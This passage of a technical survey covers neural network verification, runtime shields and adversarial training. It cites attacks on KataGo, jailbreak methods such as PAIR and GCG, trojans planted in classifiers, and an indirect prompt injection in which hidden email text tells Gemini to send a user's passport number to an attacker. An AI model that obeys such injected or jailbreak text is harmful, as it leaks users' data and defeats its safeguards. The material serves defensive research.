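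SoundnessBench avoids this difficulty by using networks with known counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be faulty. The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because verifiers usually run a quick attack first and would stop without attempting a proof if it found one.

Zhou and colleagues trained the networks with a two-part loss. The first part made the network score a wrong class above the correct one at each planted input, but by a target margin of only 0.01, because larger margins made the errors easier to find. The second part was adversarial training against a gradient attack. Training only on the attack's newest results kept undoing earlier progress, so they trained on the results from the last 300 passes through the data. In the two networks they examined, the planted errors were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified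 inputs.

The benchmark exposed false proofs by three well-known tools:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** each claimed proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their means. This happened when the tools split on the states of neurons. Splitting on inputs gave fewer false proofs, but did not eliminate them.
- **The 2023 version of Marabou** claimed 29 false proofs out of 30 on one network with tanh units and two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external optimiser, but the exact cause remained unknown.

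The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. It treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped, and returned wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers have since fixed the bug. The two tools shared the faulty code, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

No tool reported a false proof on the ReLU networks without pooling or attention layers. This is reassuring for policies, since most of those discussed so far are small networks of this kind. But a tool can pass the test by proving very little. PyRAT reported no false proofs, yet on the simplest convolutional networks it proved only 25% of the ordinary problems, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

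### Later soundness tests

The next competition adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems. Ladner and colleagues report eight penalties for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and none for the five other tools with results. These penalties may not be for false proofs, because tools are also penalized for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample.

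Hidden counterexamples may become less useful as attacks improve. The verifiers in the original study found few of them, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems. Once a tool finds a problem's counterexample, that problem no longer tests whether the tool's proof method is sound.

Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, SAT ReLU, includes properties known to be true as well as false ones. It turns 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks, each of which can produce a certain output only if its formula is satisfiable. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one. NNV received none but did not prove any of the 50 true properties, so its penalty count alone would be a misleading measure of its usefulness.

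In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) also construct problems whose answers they can derive mathematically. Their tests revealed an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance issues in popular verifiers.

Rounding can undermine a proof as well as a counterexample. In double precision, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers on a computer with a particular precision or order of operations. They could use these networks to mislead every verifier they tested.

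These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary rounding errors are usually far too small to matter if the property holds with a clear margin. König and colleagues also round every bound outwards, so that rounding cannot make the computed set too small. Their policies are less exposed to rounding errors because a decision tree only compares state variables with thresholds and does not compute long sums. For neural networks, a tool could check the actual code instead of the mathematical model, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that such tools do not scale well to large networks.

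A training loop makes verifier faults more dangerous because it keeps producing new policies until one passes. If the verifier wrongly accepts one unsafe policy in 1,000, a loop that checks 50 unsafe policies has about a 5% chance of accepting one. Training on the verifier's bounds could be worse, since gradient descent may move the weights towards networks for which the bounds are wrong.

One remedy is to prove the verifier correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable weaknesses in an earlier tool, two of them bugs and one caused by rounding. One bug let someone who chose a network's initial weights make the tool certify inputs that were not robust. The new certifier comes with a machine-checked proof that rules out all three weaknesses. Another option is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler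 program can check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require this eventually, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing method works with only one verifier.

Until such tools are common, engineers can test the verifier by planting a failure in their own policy. In a decision tree, they can change the action in one small region so that a known start state leads to a fall, confirm the fall in the simulator, and run the verifier with its usual settings. If the verifier still reports a proof, they should not trust its result for the original policy.

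## Why verification gets harder as policies grow

Even a verifier without bugs may run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. Most of the proofs so far cover small policies with at most eight state variables, while a policy that steers by camera takes thousands of numbers as input at every step. Verification can become harder because the network is larger, it has more inputs, the property covers more steps, or nobody can state the property precisely. These causes need different remedies, and one can occur without the others.

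### What the complexity results mean

Marzari and colleagues cite results showing that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether the domain contains any unsafe input is NP-hard, and finding or counting all the unsafe inputs is #P-hard.

The SAT ReLU benchmark from the previous section also shows where this difficulty comes from. Each problem starts from a logical formula with v variables, each either true (1) or false (0), and c clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The question is whether any assignment of values makes every clause true. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark turns this question into a network with c + 2v ReLUs. One ReLU is enough to represent the clause above:

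ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

This ReLU equals 1 when the clause is false, which happens only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and 0 for the other seven assignments. If the output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of the clause ReLUs, y₁ reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true. The other 2v ReLUs exclude values between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a second output y₂ can sum this term for every variable. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 then exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

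A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every formula of this kind. Every known method takes exponentially long on some of these formulas, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on all of them.

Counting unsafe inputs is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, because the count also answers that question. A search for a counterexample can stop at the first unsafe input, but a count must include all of them. For a policy with continuous inputs, the count becomes the volume of the unsafe region. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. An approximate method, PREMAP, found 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds.

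Both results describe the worst case, so they don't show that any particular policy is hard to verify. The SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables, and so up to about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four verifiers solved all 100 problems with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the same competition, runs a gradient search and then computes bounds without splitting. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, almost half.

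The competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark deliberately makes problems harder by rewriting a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can switch between zero and positive within the domain.

### Large networks and many inputs

The strongest tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. Second was Vibecheck with 3,108, a tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. These totals mix very different problems, so results for single benchmarks are more informative:

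| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generating an image and estimating a distance from it | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

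How many inputs can vary, and how far, seems to affect the difficulty of verification more than the number of parameters does. The largest networks in this table were not the hardest to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and each input varies over a small range. The networks for aircraft parts take hundreds of inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them vary in the robustness properties.

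On the CIFAR-100 images, α,β-CROWN left a fifth of the problems unsettled. Its developers, who proposed this benchmark, had removed the images that a simple bound calculation could verify, so the tool would settle a larger share of ordinary images. Each of these proofs covers only small changes to one image, whereas the proofs for controller certificates cover a whole state space, though one with at most six variables.

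Larger networks can still be harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers using a verifier's bounds and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. After 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems remained unsolved. For pixel changes of up to 2/255 on the CIFAR-10 images, widening the network raised the share of unsolved problems from 6.6% to 14.3%. For changes of up to 8/255, the share stayed at 1.3%. The networks for the larger changes were also less accurate (about 57% against 84–85%), so their training may have made them simpler.

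The action of a policy with memory depends on its hidden state as well as its current observation, so a verifier has to determine which hidden states real histories can produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual over-approximations include impossible hidden states, which lead to spurious counterexamples. Transformers add attention and softmax, which are not piecewise linear as ReLUs are, and they take histories of varying length as input.

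### How much one repair can cover

A simple calculation shows why more inputs might also make the training loop hopeless. Suppose failures could occur anywhere in the unit cube with n dimensions, and each repair fixed only a box of side 0.2. Such a box has volume 0.2ⁿ, so covering the cube takes at least

1 / 0.2ⁿ = 5ⁿ

repairs. That is 25 in two dimensions, 15,625 in six and 244,140,625 in 12. At one repair per second, the 12-dimensional cube would take nearly eight years. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the number has more than 2,000 digits.

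But neural networks generalise, so a repair rarely affects only one small box. If a ReLU in the first layer is positive on one half of the cube, changing its outgoing weight changes the next layer's inputs throughout that half, which in 12 dimensions has the volume of about 122 million of these boxes. If the policy makes the same mistake in all of them, one update could fix it everywhere. When training used whole failing regions, the certificate for the robot arm, which has six state variables, passed after an average of seven verifier calls, far fewer than 15,625 rounds. Each call followed many updates on many sampled states, so this count doesn't measure how far a single repair reaches.

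The same update can break correct behaviour in distant parts of the cube. In the VESPA experiment, for instance, the retrained cart-pole policies had longer proofs but a lower average return. There is little direct evidence on how the benefits and damage compare as the number of inputs grows, so neither the 5ⁿ estimate nor the hope of broad generalisation gives a reliable forecast.

Generalisation also helps training more than it helps verification. A proof for one box doesn't cover the next, so the verifier still has to bound the policy everywhere. For the eight-variable quadrotor trained with CT-BaB, it had to check billions of pieces.

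### Errors that grow with every step

Over a long horizon, each step starts from a set that is already too large and then adds a new error. Let eₜ be the distance by which the computed set can extend beyond the true one after t steps. If one step multiplies this distance by L and adds an error δ, then

eₜ₊₁ = L·eₜ + δ, and so e_K = δ(Lᴷ − 1)/(L − 1) when L ≠ 1.

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and then adds δ = 0.001. With L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.01, however long the run. With L = 1, it reaches 0.2 after 200 steps. With L = 1.05, it is about 0.21 after 50 steps and 346 after 200, which is useless for a state that should stay between −1 and 1.

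L depends on the shape of the verifier's sets as well as on the system. For example, suppose a system with two state variables rotates every state by 45° around the origin at each step. A square rotated by 45° needs an upright box √2 times as wide to contain it. Eight steps make a full turn, so the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

Splitting makes each piece smaller, but every piece still grows by the same factor. To keep each final box as small as the original square, the verifier would have to divide each side into 16 parts, giving 256 pieces. If the same growth occurred in 12 dimensions, it would need 16¹² pieces, or about 280 trillion. Long horizons and many inputs therefore compound each other. Zonotopes avoid this source of growth because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, but nonlinear physics and ReLUs add errors to them too. Splitting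 also uses memory, which is why many of VESPA's cart-pole runs ended early.

The number of variables and steps alone doesn't predict whether a proof will succeed. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tried to verify 12 closed-loop systems. CORA, one of the tools, took 33 seconds to verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables over five seconds of flight, or 50 control steps. That flight time is much longer than the 0.3 seconds proved for the 12-variable quadrotor discussed earlier, but the task was different. In the competition, position and velocity could each start anywhere within ±0.4, while the angles and rotation rates all started at exactly zero.

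CORA failed on a spacecraft docking task with only four state variables and 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of reachable states it computed "explodes over time", although the simulated runs looked stable. The property being verified limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 plus a small multiple of its distance from the target. In the worst permitted start state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a very small overestimate of the speed can prevent a proof.

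On the cart-pole, CORA succeeded after the range of each of the four start variables was reduced to 40% of its original length. The proof therefore covers only 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original start region. Reports of closed-loop proofs should give the volume of the start region as well as the number of steps.

### When the policy sees only pixels

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* that safety depends on the true state, not on the policy's raw inputs. For example, the rule that a car must brake when a pedestrian is less than ten metres ahead is easy to write in terms of distance. But to check an image-based policy against this rule, the verifier needs the set of all images that could show a pedestrian that close, in any clothing, weather and light. Nobody knows how to write that set as constraints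 on pixels.

Verification of image networks usually covers an easily defined set of inputs, all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. The competition's vision transformers have to tolerate changes of 1/255, or one brightness level. Changes this small are useful for testing resistance to attacks and sensor noise, but ordinary movement changes an image much more. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, the pixels along it change by all 255 levels. An ε large enough to include the shifted image would let every pixel take any value, so the set would contain every possible image.

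The MetaRoom benchmark models camera movement instead. It computes the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes as the camera moves through a model of a room. Ladner and colleagues give typical movements of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A robot moves much further than that between two frames.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik train policies to predict the true state as well as to earn reward. A simulator provides that state during training, but the deployed policy won't have it. The paper presents a method to certify the policies' safety when an attacker slightly changes the input, and two forms of adversarial training. In their experiments, adversarial training improved certified safety while keeping the reward high and the predictions accurate. The guarantee covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't apply to new scenes.

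Predicting the state also makes it possible to check perception and control separately. In the one-variable system, let the policy act on an estimate x + e instead of the true position x. The next position is then

x′ = x − 0.8(x + e) = 0.2x − 0.8e,

so the system stays in [−1, 1] as long as the error e is never larger than 1. This part of the proof involves no pixels. The difficult part is to prove that the vision network's error stays within that limit for every scene the robot may meet.

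A learned model of the camera offers a way to describe more of those scenes. A generative network G takes the true state s and a few numbers z that represent conditions such as lighting, and produces an image. Joining it to the policy gives the closed loop

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(G(sₜ, zₜ))).

The verifier now needs to consider only the ranges of s and z, because G computes the pixels. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, which Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced in 2021 for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The joined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, so a verifier can split its input domain.

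The image generators in the table above are used to test a similar idea. They produce a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of these problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. If it never learned to draw rain on the lens, the proofs don't cover rain. Two numbers also can't describe every change in a real airport. A counterexample may be an image no real camera would capture.

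Text poses a similar problem. The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes messages in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies the vector. For each sentence, the verifier checks the small network on a box that contains the vectors of several rephrasings. The vector of another rephrasing may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

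### Making the problem smaller

A smaller policy gives the verifier fewer neurons or branches to handle, but it also has less capacity for the task, and the number of state variables stays the same. Changing how a policy is trained can sometimes help verification more than shrinking the policy does. The ARCH competition included two controllers of the same size for a navigation robot, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first, but only 2.3 seconds for the second.

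Abstraction replaces the network or the state space with something simpler. The developers of the taxiing benchmark approximate their controller by linear formulas, each valid in one region. A verifier then has to prove that in each region the network's output y satisfies

A·x + b + l ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + u,

where l and u are the limits of the error. Once it has done so, the analysis of a long run can use the formulas and error limits in place of the network. Trainify's division of the state space into cells removes most of the dependence on network size, but the number of cells can grow like 5ⁿ.

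Decomposition splits one large verification problem into several small ones. For teams of agents that each act on their own observations, Marzari and colleagues discuss checking each agent separately. Suppose four robots have six state variables each, and a grid divides every variable into five parts. A single grid for the whole team has 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, cells, while four separate grids have 62,500 in total. Separate checks are enough if the team is safe whenever every robot follows its own rule, such as staying in its own part of a warehouse. But a rule that two robots must keep two metres apart depends on both of them. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks guarantee the safety of the whole team.

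Probabilistic guarantees don't depend on the input dimension. The 3/N rule needs the same number of random tests for a policy with two inputs as for one with two million, but rare failures may remain. Sampling can also map unsafe regions faster. On the collision-avoidance network that took the exact method 6,352 seconds, ε-ProVe covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. Such a map is accurate enough to choose where to train next, but not to declare the rest of the domain safe.

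### A safeguard that runs with the policy

Engineers can also leave a large policy unverified and prove the safety of a simple program that overrides it. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a system called Aegis that builds such programs. For a quadcopter with tilt angle η and angular velocity ω, its shield first computes the safe command

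κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω.

The shield replaces the neural policy's command with κ only when the two differ by more than 0.59. Aegis finds the coefficients of κ with a counterexample-guided loop, then chooses the threshold to avoid unnecessary interventions.

To guarantee that the combination is safe, a verifier has to show that the quadcopter stays safe under any command within 0.59 of κ. It can treat the difference between the command and κ as a disturbance w between −0.59 and 0.59. The neural network then doesn't appear in the proof, so its size doesn't affect how hard the proof is.

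Across eight control systems, the shields corrected every unsafe command. They intervened less often than Zhu and colleagues' shields, which evaluate long polynomials, and added less than half as much running time. The researchers also tried the shields without the neural policies and concluded that the systems need both for safe and stable operation. A controller simple enough to verify easily may therefore work well as a backup for a neural policy but poorly as its replacement.

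A more complex shield can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent around obstacles and studied the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. With a shield that checked every action, there were no collisions, but an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. The shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions.

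Corsi and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find regions where the policy needs no shield:

1. Divide the domain into regions and use sampling to estimate which are safe.
2. Run a complete verifier on the regions that appear safe, and mark any that fail as unsafe.
3. Merge the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones.
4. Run the shield only when the agent is in one of these regions.

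Merging may include some safe states, which causes unnecessary checks but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The shield was then active for 29–45% of the steps, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. Formal verification took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for a second task, robot navigation, to save time, so the guarantee for that task is only probabilistic.

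The method speeds up the shield, but it requires verifying the policy again, so it faces the same limits on size and dimension. A shield that checks every action avoids those limits but needs more computation while the system runs. Both kinds of shield need a formal safety property, a model of the environment, and the current state. A car that steers by camera would therefore need another reliable way to measure its distance from a pedestrian, such as radar. If the shield relied on the same vision network as the policy, one perception error could cause both to fail.

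## Training on failures when no verifier exists

When no verifier can handle the problem, engineers can still search for failures, train the policy on them and search again, but they cannot show that the property holds over the whole domain.

The lack of a proof matters most when someone is looking for failures on purpose. Suppose engineers have trained a policy against n attacks, and it now withstands all of them. An attacker who can query the finished policy can search beyond those n for the attack that works best against it. A proof would cover that attack too, but training covers it only if the policy has learned something that generalises beyond the n attacks. The 3/N rule doesn't apply here, because the attacker does not pick cases at random.

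### Go programs and newly trained attackers

The board game Go is a favourable setting for this kind of training. Its rules give an exact model of the environment and every game has a clear winner, so only the verifier is missing. No program can check a policy on every arrangement of stones, because each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows up to 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements.

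KataGo, an open-source Go program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. Its search is measured in visits, and it is already stronger than any human at about 64 visits per move. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second network that beat it in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. This attacker plays so badly in general that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, whereas a human player would capture the stones inside before the ring could be captured. One of the researchers learned to carry out this "cyclic attack" by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

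Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions that show the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill in normal games. Each new version usually beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 search visits per move.

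The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board by combining local patterns, which might explain why they misjudge large rings.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the finished networks. In the table, "compute" is the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defending network's.

| Defence | New attacker | Compute | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
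|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Non-cyclic | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 9% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 26% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% |
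| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's attacker has such a high compute share partly because the transformer had little training. Most of the attacker's compute was also spent training the older attacker it started from. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

All three defences failed against new attackers, though to different degrees. The original attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to win 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of defence, the strongest attacker had used 7,337 GPU-days and won 59%. More search also helped KataGo and nearly eliminated its losses to one attacker. However, the defence reduced KataGo's ordinary strength. The undefended network won 66% of its games against the ninth-round network when both used 4,096 visits.

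Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, with changes to the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but training KataGo on one variant did not reliably protect it against the next. In the attack that did not use a ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

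Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. The experiment does not show how large the collection would have to be, and without a verifier, the training loop gives engineers no way to tell when it is complete. The results also cover only networks up to May 2024, so they provide little evidence about how well later versions of KataGo withstand attacks.

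### People searching for failures in a text filter

Language tasks often lack both a verifier and a formal property to verify. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied a system that continues a story by one sentence and must never introduce an injury to a character. One language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those it flagged as introducing an injury. The classifier failed when it accepted a sentence that did introduce one. Since no formula defines an injury, people had to label the examples.

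The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then added failures in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. The three rounds supplied 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively.

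The researchers then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure:

| | Before training on failures | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but they still found failures. The tool also offset much of the protection from training. Contractors using it needed 26 minutes against the trained classifier, only slightly more than the 20 minutes they had needed without it against the original. The searcher's skill mattered too. The contractors' later examples were mostly borderline or ambiguous, whereas the researchers used the same tool to find failures that directly described injury.

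A test on ordinary story continuations showed no improvement. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious examples before training on failures and two afterwards. There could still have been a real change, since two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The researchers had also set a strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%. This made misses rare even before training on failures, but it also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples.

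Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of these failures had been present from the start and three rounds of searching had missed them. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and a larger model would probably recognize more of the indirect descriptions, but Ziegler and colleagues expected the basic problem to remain.

### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

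Both projects could train only on failures that someone had found. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this limit by attacking the network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute. Let f be the first part of the network, which turns an input x into activations, and let g be the rest, which turns those activations into an output. Training minimises

the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

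Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula with g(f(x + δ)), so the change δ applies to the input.

An example with a single hidden unit shows why latent adversarial training might help. Suppose the unit's activation h is positive only when a rare phrase appears in the input, and the unit adds w·h to the score of a harmful answer, with w = 5. If the phrase never occurs in the training data, h is always 0. The gradient of w·h with respect to w is h, so it is also 0, and training leaves w unchanged. Latent adversarial training can set h to 1 directly, without anyone having to find the phrase. The score then rises by 5, the gradient becomes 1, and training lowers w.

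Some of the activations this search reaches cannot result from any real input. They resemble the spurious counterexamples of an over-approximating verifier, and training on them can waste some of the network's capacity. The search also uses projected gradient descent, so it cannot prove that no harmful activation remains within distance ε.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on failures absent from training. They planted "trojans" in an image classifier, which made it give a wrong answer whenever a certain patch or object appeared. They then trained it further on clean images with either input or latent perturbations, and tested it on the trojans and on 18 other kinds of attack. They scored each method by combining accuracy on normal images with accuracy under attack. Latent training improved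 this score by 68% more than input training did, both for the 18 other attacks and for the patch trojans. For trojans triggered by objects, its advantage was only 1.5%.

The gains were much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues used the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues and tested classifiers on the human-written attacks from that project. Latent training had an advantage of 1.1% on these and 1.0% on planted trojans. When they trained a chat model, latent training removed trojans better than input training with one dataset but worse with another, although the trojans were the same. The results also depended on which layer they perturbed, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

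Training against one kind of failure sometimes made others worse. Most of the image classifiers trained against small pixel changes became less accurate under 18 other attacks. Training on failures can also teach a model to hide a fault instead of removing it.

### A targeted version for chat models

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) directed the perturbations at a specific failure. For each harmful request, they had a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. They searched for the perturbation δ that made ỹ most likely, then trained the model to give y despite δ. They perturbed four layers at once and included ordinary conversations in the training to keep the model useful.

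They evaluated the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a small chat model. "Refusal training" used pairs of refusals and harmful answers, with no perturbations during training. The last column shows results for training that also perturbs the internal layers and the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words.

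| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model keeps rewriting the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search for added text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automatic search for added text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
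| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

These results are encouraging because the model was not trained on any of the text attacks. Refusal training alone made PAIR more successful, but adding perturbations cut its success rate to less than half the original. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, although its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The internal perturbations' contribution is unclear because the last column also includes embedding perturbations. The automatic grader also counted some failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

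The method also takes little compute. On Llama 2 7B, a similar model, it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defence that searches for actual attack text during training. Reducing the compute needed to find attacks could help with the problem that Tseng and colleagues faced in Go, and they suggest latent adversarial training as one way to generate more attacks. But when Sheshadri and colleagues tried to break their Llama 3 model by hand, they still found prompting strategies that worked.

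### Testing language models on new attacks

More recent work separates the attacks used in training from those used in the test. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a defence to learn which of a language model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. Attention heads are the components that pass information between words. The researchers trained one version on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and text from the automatic GCG search, and three other versions on just one of these families each.

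| Training data | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests accepted | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG text only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |

The version trained only on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected nearly as many attacks as the version trained on everything, so the defence had learned more than the surface features of particular jailbreaks. Transfer between existing attack families is still an easier test than an attack designed for the finished defence. KataGo also generalised to all the earlier attackers, but then lost to new ones.

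*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to run the harder test on Google's Gemini models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of the latest email, and hidden text in it tells the model to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same hidden text has to work across many conversations.

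The researchers built attacks that use the model's responses to improve the hidden text. One makes random additions to the text and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely. Another, called TAP, measures how far the model's response is from the function call the attacker wants and continues from the closest attempts. In every scenario, at least one of three attacks succeeded on more than 70% of 500 test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. A fourth method turned successful attacks into thousands of variations, which the developers used to train Gemini 2.5.

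The researchers warn that training on attacks written by people may not protect a model from new attacks, even in the same scenario, because people cover too few possibilities. They also reject tests with a fixed set of attacks, which earlier research found to give a false sense of security. After retraining, attacks therefore need to be rerun from the start and adapted to the new weights. The success rate should be reported with the number of queries allowed, just as the Go results should be reported with the attacker's compute and KataGo's visits, because a low success rate after 100 queries is much weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate after 100,000.

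### The case for guarantees for general AI

If searches can never rule out a catastrophic failure, one response is to build the missing parts of a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment;
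- a safety specification, which states the property the system must satisfy;
- a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

In the cart-pole task, the equations of motion are the world model, the limits on the pole and cart are the safety specification, and VESPA's box method is the verifier. The proposal extends this structure to much more general systems. It needs a world model because many harms depend on what happens after an action. The same sentence can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, so a rule about the words alone would not be enough.

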